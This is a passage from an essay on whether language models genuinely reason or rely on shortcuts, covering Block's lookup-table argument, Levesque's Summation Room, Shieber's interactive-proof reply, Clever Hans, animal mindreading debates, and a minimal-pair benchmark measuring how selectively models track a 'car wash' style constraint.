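Irrational thinkers are therefore possible, but this doesn't fully answer the argument for premise 1. The teacher already has good grounds for believing that the pupil reasons, partly because the pupil gets other things right. Stoljar and Zhang ask whether we would have grounds for believing that a system makes inferences if it never gets anything right. If we call such a system irrational in Gottlieb and colleagues' sense, we assume that it makes inferences, which is the point in dispute.

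Premise 2 seems the weaker of the two. It relies on the assumption that a system trained on text could have beliefs only about text, which has to be argued for separately. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories of what makes an internal state represent something in the world, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

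### Could a model think only by association?

Gottlieb and colleagues propose that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association. They assume for the sake of argument that a model has mental states about the world, and ask how anyone can change the transitions between those states.

Further training on text can weaken a learned transition between tokens. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link weakens, which they count as extinction. Developers can also train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A model that has learned to say "that's a stupid question" from internet forums will stop saying it after enough low ratings, which they count as counterconditioning.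 Gottlieb and colleagues exclude changes to how randomly the software picks tokens, because these don't target any particular transition.

Conversation is the difficult case. If a user writes that x = 1 gives 3, x = 2 gives 5 and x = 3 gives 7, and asks about x = 4, a model can answer 9, which fits the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they deny that it is a response to reasons, because a model's parameters don't change during a conversation. They argue that a consideration can't be someone's reason for a conclusion unless she believes it, and that if a model has beliefs, its parameters encode them, so nothing the user writes can become a belief.

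This is the most doubtful step in the argument. Besides its fixed parameters, a model has activations, temporary internal values that it computes afresh for each prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations of the world in these activations. If an activation can represent the fact that the car is already at the car wash, and the model's advice changes because of it, then that fact functions largely as a reason. The change won't last into the next conversation, but a person with severe amnesia can also follow an argument and forget it by the next day. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the amnesiac at least has a short-lived belief. The dispute would then be about what counts as a belief rather than how the model got from one state to the next.

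The test can also misclassify a general procedure. The small network described in the previous section learned to trace a value through a chain of variables. If only more training can change how it does this, the test classifies its steps as associative, even though they work for any variables and values. That conflicts with Gottlieb and colleagues' own description of an association as a direct link with no rule in between. They cite research suggesting that networks of this design don't handle variables, but that is hard to reconcile with what the small network learned. Their test is better evidence about how models learn than about what a trained model does with a prompt.

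### The appearance of explanation

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) examines abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained is reasoning this way. In inference to the best explanation, the reasoner also compares the possible causes. If a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, a burglar may have taken it or a friend may have borrowed it, but a broken lock would favour the burglary.

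Language models produce text that reads like abduction, or inference to the most likely explanation. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then pick the battery as more likely. Floridi and colleagues hold that no abduction has taken place, and that the model has learned from many human explanations what such answers contain, including that they tend to end with the most likely cause. They describe models as "stochastic", or driven by probabilities, at the core and abductive only on the surface. A model on its own also can't go on to test the hypothesis it suggests, as a human investigator can.

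This explanation is credible for a familiar problem such as a flat battery. But Floridi and colleagues made up their sample dialogues as illustrations, so the evidence has to come from the other studies they cite. Some of those found that models failed when a puzzle changed slightly. As with "drive", a high probability for "battery" could come from familiar wording or from comparing the possible causes. If the user adds that the headlights are shining brightly, a weak battery becomes less likely, and a process that compares causes should give it less weight.

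### A table, an algorithm and a set of partial rules

To see where the accounts of inference disagree, suppose that the answer to every walk-or-drive question depends only on four yes-or-no facts: whether the errand requires the car at the destination, whether the car is already there, whether there is a heavy load, and whether the destination is far away. There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the car is already there, the answer is "walk", because there is nothing to drive. Otherwise, the answer is "drive" if the errand requires the car, the load is heavy, or the destination is far away, and "walk" if none of these is true.

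One system stores the 16 answers in a table. Another works through the conditions just given, which are an exact algorithm. A third has a collection of partial rules: drive if the errand requires the car, drive if the load is heavy, drive if the place is far, and otherwise walk. The third system ignores where the car is, so it gets seven of the 16 combinations wrong. In practice it would almost always be right, since people rarely ask whether to drive a car that is somewhere else.

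If we grant that the states inside each system represent errands, the accounts give roughly these verdicts on whether the system reasons:

| Account | Table | Exact algorithm | Partial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | No | No | No |
| Broome | No | Only if the steps seem right to the system | Only if the steps seem right to the system |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | No | Yes, if a general rule applies to sentence-like states | Yes, on the same condition |
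| Kornblith | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Buckner | No | Unclear, since it doesn't work by resemblance | Yes, if resemblance to past cases triggers the rules |

Whether a system meets the condition in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's row depends on how it is built. If it stores "if the errand requires the car, drive" as a sentence and has a general operation for applying any "if … then" sentence, it makes inferences. If an engineer links "requires the car" directly to "drive", the system gives the same answers without making inferences.

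Boghossian and Broome each set a condition that a step either meets or doesn't, so whether it counts as reasoning is a yes-or-no matter. Boghossian requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and Broome requires the step to seem right to her. Boghossian does number inferences from 1.25 (a child's) to 2.0 (fully explicit), but this scale ranks how explicit human reasoning is and doesn't include machines.

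If reasoning is a matter of how answers depend on facts, it comes in degrees. The partial rules use three of the four facts. Adding the rule "if the car is already there, walk" ahead of the others would make them give the right answer in all 16 cases. It would be odd to say that this one addition turned something that wasn't reasoning at all into reasoning.

Coverage can't be the only measure, however, because the table already covers every case. Unlike the algorithm, the table never uses the same step for two different cases. As with addition, this makes the table harder to extend. If a fifth fact becomes relevant, such as whether the road is closed to cars, the table needs 16 new entries, while the algorithm needs one new check. On this view, a system comes closer to reasoning as its answers depend on more of the relevant facts and as it uses the same steps for a wider range of cases. A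 language model could do well on errands that require a car and still recommend driving when the car is already at the car wash.

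## Could a system with no reasoning pass every test of behaviour?

The table of 16 answers gives the right advice on every errand it covers, yet what it does is not clearly reasoning under any of the accounts of inference. It would fail a test that asked about anything else. Philosophers have asked what would follow if a table covered every possible conversation.

### A machine that stores every conversation

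In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces the best-known objection back to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They pointed out that a designer could, in principle, give a machine a fixed response to every possible input. With a suitable "dictionary" of responses, the machine would pass without doing what we usually call thinking.

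The philosopher Ned Block turned this remark into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A person can type only so much in an hour, so an hour-long test allows an enormous but finite number of possible conversations. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

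The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

If the judge asks the car wash question, the machine might type "Drive, because the car has to be there." If the judge adds that the car is already there, the machine looks up the entry for that exchange and types "Then walk." Its answers change whenever the relevant facts change, as they would if a genuine mechanism produced them. No family of prompts could expose this machine, because the programmers have written a sensible reply to every prompt in the family.

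Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

### What the argument proves

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything one might be asked. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His machine has this capacity but no intelligence, so the capacity isn't sufficient for intelligence. Two systems could therefore match in everything they do, and in everything they would do if asked something else, while only one of them thinks, a view Block calls psychologism.

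He says only that intelligence requires processing with a certain "richness" that his machine lacks. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

Block thinks that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own rather than its builders'. But when the conversation machine makes a pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to be a chess genius because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

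In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This view requires a difference between the machine's conversation and an intelligent person's. One possible difference is that a machine whose answers were recorded last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss it either.

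Even if Block is right, good behaviour can still be strong evidence of intelligence. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but anyone who saw it would conclude that the coin was biased. In the same way, we can conceive of a machine that talks sensibly without thinking, but that doesn't show how likely a given sensible talker is to be one.

Block considers the objection that his machine is too big to exist. On a rough estimate there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's test might contain 100 sentences, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. This is fair for his purpose, but size matters a great deal when we ask about a real system.

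### The Summation Room

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque argues against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book. Levesque replaces conversation with a task simple enough to analyse. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the total.

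The room contains a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until the last number leads to an entry with the total. Levesque takes it as obvious that this person isn't adding.

But the book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even at Levesque's generous estimate of about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A shorter book wouldn't help, because if it contained 10²⁰ of the totals, the chance of finding a random list in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

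A pamphlet could replace the giant book. It contains a 100-entry table of single-digit sums and instructions for adding column by column with carries, as the carrying machine did. Levesque's instructions require three look-ups per digit, so the person consults the table 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 times instead of the giant book once. Levesque holds that anyone who learns this procedure has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

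The person with the pamphlet also looks things up, so looking things up can't alone disqualify the person with the giant book. To find the difference, Levesque imagines a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Someone who used it to add twenty numbers, one at a time and with carries, would be adding in base ten billion. But if the task were only to add two such numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and its user wouldn't be adding. For Levesque, adding means breaking the problem into parts and combining the partial results, by a method that extends easily to longer lists.

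He concludes that anyone who reliably gives the right total, without a calculator or other help, must be adding in some form. This is convincing for sums, because each list has exactly one right total and a method that ignored even one digit of one number would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Levesque then argues that if nobody can fake sums, nobody can fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complex. This argument is less convincing, because a conversation also allows more room for error. Many replies to the same remark are acceptable, and a vague one is often enough.

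### How much could a language model look up?

Levesque thought that 10²⁰ stored numbers was about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. A language model has much less room. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits,

or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers has 10²⁰ entries. Even at one bit per entry, it would take up over six million times as much space as the model. At 35 bits per entry, which is enough to write out any of the sums, it would take up over 200 million times as much.

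The largest complete table of this kind that would fit in the model covers pairs of five-digit numbers. A table for six-digit numbers would need 10¹² × 21 = 2.1 × 10¹³ bits, which is more than the whole model. So although Levesque allows that a device could produce the sum of two ten-digit numbers by look-up alone, a model of this size couldn't. If it reliably added random ten-digit numbers without a calculator, it would have to be computing the sums.

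The calculation assumes that each answer is stored separately. But a short program can produce every entry in the table, because sums follow a pattern. The storage limit therefore rules out a list of answers but not a compact rule, whether exact or approximate. We also have to count everything the system can consult, because a chat assistant that searches the web can find answers that would never fit in its parameters.

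### Random questions as statistical evidence

Conversation has no equivalent of Levesque's pamphlet, so we can't inspect the alternatives to a table as he did. Shieber argues that a judge can still get very strong evidence against a table by asking questions. He uses an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, which is an exchange of messages that convinces someone of a claim with a small, known chance of error.

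In one such proof, Peter claims that two large diagrams of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one of the diagrams, scrambles it and asks Peter which one it came from. Peter can work out the answer if the diagrams really are different and he has enough computing power, but he can only guess if they are the same. If they repeat the test twenty times, his chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

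Shieber applies the same approach to a system's general ability. Say that a system has the ability if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions, including those that nobody ever asks. The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the system if it handles at least 75% of them. The chance that a system without the ability will pass is then less than

e^(−k/16)

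With 100 sequences this is about one in 500, and with 1,000 it is about one in 10²⁷. The exact thresholds don't matter much, provided there is a gap between them.

A system that handles half of all possible sequences by memorising them must store all of those sequences. Shieber estimates that English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. He puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, and 2ⁿ exceeds this once n reaches about 670, which is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, there would be too many plausible conversations of about 800 words to store.

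For a model with 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, the same calculation gives a length of only about 44 characters. The question "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" has 55 characters. By Shieber's estimate, there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ plausible texts of that length, over two thousand for every bit in the model. An error in our estimate of the model's size would hardly matter, since making the model a thousand times larger would add only about ten characters to the length. A model can store the answer to this question, which is now famous, but it can't store an answer to every question of the same length that someone might ask.

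Block had already considered adding a condition to exclude machines with enormous storage, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed him on the point. Block replied that the condition is about internal processing, so anyone who adds it has conceded that behaviour alone isn't enough. Shieber accepts the logical point but answers that behaviour can still provide evidence that a system meets the condition. He claims only to have defeated Block's objection to Turing's test, and leaves open whether some other objection succeeds.

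The strength of the evidence from a behavioural test depends on how the judge chooses the questions. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which a presenter asks only what the program can handle. The transcript looks impressive to an outsider, but someone who knows how the presenter chose the questions learns nothing from it. Anyone who reads a published test score is in the outsider's position. The forum post *The flawed Turing test* makes the related point that the first machines to pass a well-known test will be ones built to pass it. It adds that a longer and more intricate test would give more confidence in the result.

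### Could the table itself be intelligent?

Drew McDermott raises a different objection to Block in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013). He argues that we can't assume the table lacks intelligence.

McDermott insists that we first take the table's size seriously. If the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, there are over 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. He estimates that the table for an hour's conversation would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. Programming tricks could shrink it. For example, a judge might say "My name is Pradeep" and later ask the machine to repeat the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, but a program could store the name and use the same branch for all of them. McDermott objects that someone who starts doing this is no longer describing a table but designing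 a conversational program, and has to show that it would work.

McDermott also asks where the replies would come from. If a team of people thought up every one, the machine would only relay their thoughts after a delay. So he starts instead with a program that accurately models a person's mind, which he treats as a possibility we can't yet rule out. A compiler could work through this program in advance, create a branch for every message the judge might send, and store the program's reply to each. It would repeat this for each later message and eventually turn the whole program into a table.

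No step in this process changes the program's replies. McDermott finds no point at which the program would stop being intelligent, so he concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table does too.

The same process would turn the carrying machine from earlier into a table of 10,000 sums. A programmer could run the carrying steps for 47 + 38, store the answer 85, and do the same for every other sum until stored answers had replaced all the steps. Each replacement leaves the outputs unchanged, but by the end the machine no longer carries when someone types in a sum, because the carrying happened when the programmer filled in the table. There may be no precise point at which the machine stopped adding, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald, but it doesn't follow that the finished table adds.

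McDermott is more persuasive about the origin of the table. Unless it arose by chance, some earlier process had to work out the sensible replies. For a language model, the people who wrote the training text did much of that work, and a correct answer may repeat what one of them concluded. That explanation becomes less plausible the less a question resembles anything they wrote about.

### Shortcuts take up very little space

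Levesque and Shieber give good reasons to believe that a language model doesn't contain a complete list of answers. But critics who say that models cheat usually mean that they rely on shortcuts rather than such a list. A shortcut can apply to a vast number of questions because it depends on only a small part of each one.

The rule "If the place is close, recommend walking" fits on one line and gives an answer to every walk-or-drive question that mentions a distance. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, worked similarly. Block describes a version with about 200 lines of code that looked for keywords in a fixed order of priority, so "My father is afraid of everybody" would trigger a stock question about the user's father. When it found no keyword, it could return to something the user had said earlier or give an all-purpose reply, so it could respond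 to any message. It fooled people in short conversations, but rarely for long if they set out to probe it.

Even the Summation Room allows shortcuts if we change the task slightly. Suppose the person only has to say whether the total is more than 100 billion, which is about the average for random lists. They could add up only the first digit of each of the twenty ten-digit numbers and say "yes" if the result was more than 90. They would be right about 97% of the time. They couldn't be using a table, because there are still 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, but they wouldn't have worked out the total either. "Walk or drive?" also has only two possible answers, so a shortcut is much more likely to get it right than to get a twelve-digit sum right.

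A shortcut can even have a general ability in Shieber's sense. The partial rules in the previous section are right in nine of the 16 possible cases (56%), which is above his illustrative threshold of half. If the judge drew questions from everyday life, the same rules would score close to 100%. Asking more questions of that kind would make a lucky result less likely, but it wouldn't reveal the fact missing from the rules.

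Block suggested that a modest set of stored conversations plus "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's might do as well as most people in Turing's test. McDermott replied that no program built this way had come close, and that anyone who thinks one could should build it. He was right to ask for more than a vague appeal to tricks. But language models learn from far more text than any programmer could turn into rules by hand, so we can infer little from ELIZA's failures about how many shortcuts training can produce, or how well they would work together.

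### What is possible and what is credible

Block was arguing about what intelligence is, so he needed only one conceivable machine. The dispute over language models is about existing systems whose size we know at least roughly, so we need to know which explanations of their answers are credible.

McDermott cites a similar distinction from Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They argue that Turing didn't define thinking, and claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in his test would think. An impossibly large table doesn't refute that claim. McDermott writes that he can't see what difference other possible worlds make. The distinction matters here because a process that no real computer could run can't explain why a real model answered "drive".

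A sceptic therefore has to propose a specific shortcut, because it isn't enough that a system could conceivably give the right answers without reasoning. The shortcut must fit in the model, be something training could plausibly have produced, and give the answers the model actually gave. The rule "In walk-or-drive questions, recommend driving" meets these conditions if all we know is that the model answered the car wash question correctly. It fails the last condition if the same model recommends walking to someone who only wants a gift card.

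A sceptic can agree that no model stores a reply to every conversation and still deny that the model reasons. Someone who thinks it does therefore needs to show that it correctly answers questions on which the plausible shortcuts give wrong answers.

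## How can a family of prompts tell the two explanations apart?

Researchers can test for a shortcut by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A family of closely related prompts that differ in controlled ways makes this test systematic. For example, a car wash might be 50 metres away in one prompt and five kilometres away in another. A family can separate the two explanations of "drive" only if they predict different answers to some of its prompts.

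### When an answer counts as evidence

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let T be the hypothesis that a model tracks the constraint, meaning that it recommends driving when the errand requires the car to be there and otherwise goes by distance. Let D be the hypothesis that it always prefers driving. If the model gives the answer a, then

P(T | a) / P(D | a) = [P(T) / P(D)] × [P(a | T) / P(a | D)]

The left side is how many times more probable T is than D after we see the answer. The first fraction on the right is the same comparison before we see it. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the answer would be under each hypothesis.

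Suppose the model gives the answer predicted by the true hypothesis 95% of the time. On the car wash question both hypotheses predict "drive", so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and someone who thought T and D equally likely beforehand should still think so. Asking the question a hundred more times or rewording it won't help, because a model that always prefers driving would be right every time. Bhatt (2025), in *Bhatt Conjectures*, defines reasoning partly as solving a problem however someone restates it, and calls benchmarks of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

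If the person is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, T now predicts "walk", while D still predicts "drive". If the model answers "walk", the likelihood ratio for T over D is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so someone who began at 10 to 1 against T should end at 19 to 10 in its favour. If it answers "drive", the ratio is 1/19, which is equally strong evidence for D.

We can't multiply by 19 again for each further run of the gift card question, because the model may react oddly to the words "gift card" and would then do so on every run. A question about a different errand gives more independent evidence.

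There are also more than two hypotheses to consider. The table shows what four of them predict for four prompts.

| Hypothesis | Wash the car, 50 m away | Buy a gift card, 50 m away | Buy a gift card, 5 km away | Wash the car, already at the car wash 50 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the constraint | Drive | Walk | Drive | Walk |
| Always prefers driving | Drive | Drive | Drive | Drive |
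| Goes by distance alone | Walk | Walk | Drive | Walk |
| Drives if the errand is washing a car, otherwise goes by distance | Drive | Walk | Drive | Drive |

The gift card question reveals a fixed preference for driving. A model that reacts to the mention of washing a car still gets the first three prompts right, so only the last prompt separates it from a model that tracks the constraint.

### The horse that seemed to calculate

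Psychologists used the same logic more than a century ago on Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The person questioning Hans normally knew the answer, so Hans would tap the right number whether he was calculating or picking up signals from people. In a series of experiments reported in *Clever Hans*, Pfungst arranged for nobody present to know the answer.

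Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see it, and in 8% of 49 trials when only the horse could. For sums, his owner, Mr von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31 right.

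These results showed that Hans depended on people, but not how. Pfungst planned to eliminate the horse's senses one at a time and started with sight, fitting him with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort couldn't explain the failures.

Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the expected number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. This explanation predicted behavior that nobody would otherwise have expected. For example, when Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

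Some of what had impressed onlookers was no evidence that Hans was thinking. If the head movement came slightly late, he pulled back a foot that was already on its way down, and seemed to have caught his own mistake. A thinking horse might do that, but so would a horse waiting for a signal.

Pfungst's calendar test shows how easily information can leak into an experiment. Hans gave the correct weekday for four of 14 dates, although the questioner didn't know the answers. But the horse's keeper was standing nearby, and he said he had known those four answers. When Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, whose weekdays the keeper didn't know, Hans failed completely.

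### Chimpanzees and a rival that always fits

Pfungst could separate his hypotheses because he could remove the questioner's knowledge while leaving the sum unchanged. Researchers have had more trouble testing whether chimpanzees read minds, meaning that they attribute mental states such as seeing or wanting to others. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee tended to avoid food that a dominant rival had seen. It may have understood that the rival saw the food, or it may have learned how dominant animals behave when nothing stands between them and food.

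In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) accept that chimpanzees form concepts of regularities in behaviour, but argue that adding a theory of mind explains nothing further. They say more experiments won't help if these still depend on whether the animal interprets those regularities in terms of mental states. In a diagram that appears in *Snipping or Editing?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober draws the two hypotheses as causal chains. In both, the dominant animal's behaviour causes the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour, and the chain ends with what the subordinate does. The mindreading hypothesis adds the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind as a link just before the end.

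*Nonhuman Mindreading* quotes the philosopher Robert Lurz on why the difficulty is so general. An animal can attribute mental states to others only on the basis of something it observes, so every mindreading hypothesis has a "complementary" hypothesis, on which the animal uses the same observations to predict behaviour directly. According to American Scientist, Lurz's answer is to devise situations in which the two hypotheses make different predictions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindreading Animals* explains that he proposes using illusions because the way things look to another animal then differs from the way they are.

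Experiments with illusions haven't ended the dispute. Some later ones used a curtain that looked solid from a distance, but one group of apes had learned up close that they could see through it. Henley and Povinelli argue that the apes could have predicted what others would do without thinking about seeing, and that the experimenters had assumed what they wanted to test. Looking back after twenty years, Povinelli writes that he must considerably dampen his earlier optimism about such experiments.

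Halina, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, thinks that the sceptics ask too much. Data that fit a hypothesis support it only if the test would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were. If a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on scales that register only changes of a kilogram or more, the reading supports the claim that she lost less than five kilograms. It also fits the claim that she lost less than half a kilogram, but doesn't support it. Halina objects that sceptics often adapt the behaviour-reading hypothesis to each new result, so its fit with those results doesn't support it. She asks them to provide independent evidence for a rival explanation before anyone has to rule it out.

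This reply works well against a sceptic who makes up a new rule after every experiment, but less well against Lurz's point. If the complementary hypothesis were true, the experiments would still come out as the mindreading hypothesis predicts, so by Halina's own standard they can't detect that error. She answers that so many successful predictions would be an unlikely coincidence, but they are no coincidence if both hypotheses rely on the same observations.

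A version of Lurz's problem also arises for language models. A model learns that the car is at home only through tokens, so for every hypothesis that it uses this fact, there is a rival hypothesis that it only responds to the tokens that convey it. If the model responds the same way however the fact is expressed, no family of prompts can tell the two hypotheses apart. But a process that responded this reliably, and changed its answer whenever the fact changed, would already be a genuine mechanism as defined here. Researchers therefore need to exclude rules that respond to something else, such as a short distance or the word "wash", rather than find an extra link of the kind in Sober's diagram.

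### Pairs that differ by one fact

Li and colleagues began with the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). It contains 500 prompts in which an attractive option, such as the closest, quickest or cheapest, may conflict with an unstated requirement. In one example, someone must choose between carrying a 500-pound gun safe upstairs alone and hiring movers. HOB also contains versions without the requirement, such as one that replaces the safe with a desk lamp.

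Many of these rewrites changed too much. One prompt is about getting a car washed before a road trip, at a car wash five minutes from the user's apartment. Its counterpart is about collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday, and it mentions neither the road trip nor the apartment. If a model answers the two prompts differently, any of these changes could be the reason.

For the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues built a second set, CORE-100, from 100 minimal pairs. Each pair has two prompts that differ by one small edit, which reverses the correct answer. The constraint applies in the Active prompt but not in the Removed prompt. The goal, the two options and the answer format stay the same, the lengths differ by at most two words, and at least 80% of the characters must match on a similarity score. For example, a pair might keep the wish to have the car washed and change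 only where the car is. The prompts in a pair differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, against ten words in a comparable sample from HOB.

Five human raters answered each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action for the Active prompt and at least four on the opposite action for the Removed prompt. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Two other people compared the versions and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues excluded 41 of the 141 candidates. One depended on the false assumption that household bleach can't chlorinate a pool, and another on the assumption that jewellers don't replace watch batteries, though many do.

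Each scenario also has two longer versions. One states the requirement outright, for instance that a couch is far too heavy to carry, and the other adds a clause of the same length and form that does not state it. In July 2026, Li and colleagues ran all 400 prompts seven times each on ten models, for a total of about 28,000 runs.

### Measuring selectivity

Every scenario has one action that the constraint calls for, such as driving or hiring movers. Let p_A be how often a model chooses that action when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it chooses the same action when the constraint is gone. Selectivity is the difference:

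S = p_A − p_R

A model that always recommends driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0. A model that always recommends walking also scores 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. Any fixed preference cancels out, however strong. A model that chose the constrained action exactly when the constraint applied would score 1.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required action every time the constraint applied, and 18.4% of the time when it didn't:

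S = 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816

For GPT-5.4 the difference is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610, and for the human raters it is 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867. The last column below counts the pairs on which a model's most frequent answer switched in the right direction.

| | p_A | p_R | S | Correct switches out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 81 |
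| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 41 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | not given |

The raters' score is probably too high for a fair comparison, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect record on the Active prompts, but in 19 scenarios it usually kept recommending the required action after the requirement was removed. GPT-5.4 did so in 29 scenarios, and in another eight it usually missed the requirement when it applied. GPT-5.4 has a better Active score than GPT-OSS-120B but worse selectivity, so ranking the models by Active score alone would put these two in the wrong order.

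Even Llama 4 Scout scored well above zero, and the other five models scored above 0.6, so a fixed preference for the more demanding option can't be the whole explanation for any of the ten models. It may still be part of the explanation. For example, such a preference would produce exactly the answers Claude Opus 4.6 gave in its 19 failures.

An average can also hide a weakness in one kind of problem. Sixteen pairs are about whether something has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. GPT-5.4 chose the right action only 47% of the time on the Active prompts in those pairs, but every time on the other four kinds of problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on all 16.

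Llama 4 Scout's success rate rose from about 80% to 97% when a longer version of the prompt stated the requirement. The matching clause that left the requirement unstated made no difference. Much of this model's difficulty seems to be in working out what the errand requires, since it usually acts on the requirement when the prompt states it.

Pairs also help test supposed improvements. Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions before answering the HOB prompts, and counted a prompt as correct only if all ten samples were right. Overall, the score rose by 6.6 percentage points, but it fell by 9.9 points on the prompts with a constraint and rose by 29.8 on the rewrites without one. The instruction had not made the model better at noticing requirements, though someone who saw only the overall score would have thought it had.

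### What happens as the distance grows

In CORE-100 the constraint is either there or not. Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models, and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. They used the logarithmic score from their test of six phrasings, in which a positive number favours WALK and a negative one DRIVE:

s = log P(WALK) − log P(DRIVE)

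For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows, because people walk to a nearby café and drive to a distant one. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so a model that fully tracked the constraint would produce a flat line on the DRIVE side. A model that ignored the constraint would produce the same curve for both errands.

None of the seven did either. The car wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but it lay closer to DRIVE by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1 for coffee and 2.4 for the car wash, which means the odds for walking were about 450 to one for coffee and 11 to one for the car wash. The need to have the car there cut the odds for walking by a factor of about 40, but the model still preferred walking and didn't switch to driving until the car wash was a kilometre away.

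The requirement shifted Qwen3.5-27B's curve without flattening it, so it affects the model's answer but doesn't decide it. The model seems to add the requirement to the distance as one more consideration, when the requirement should make the distance irrelevant.

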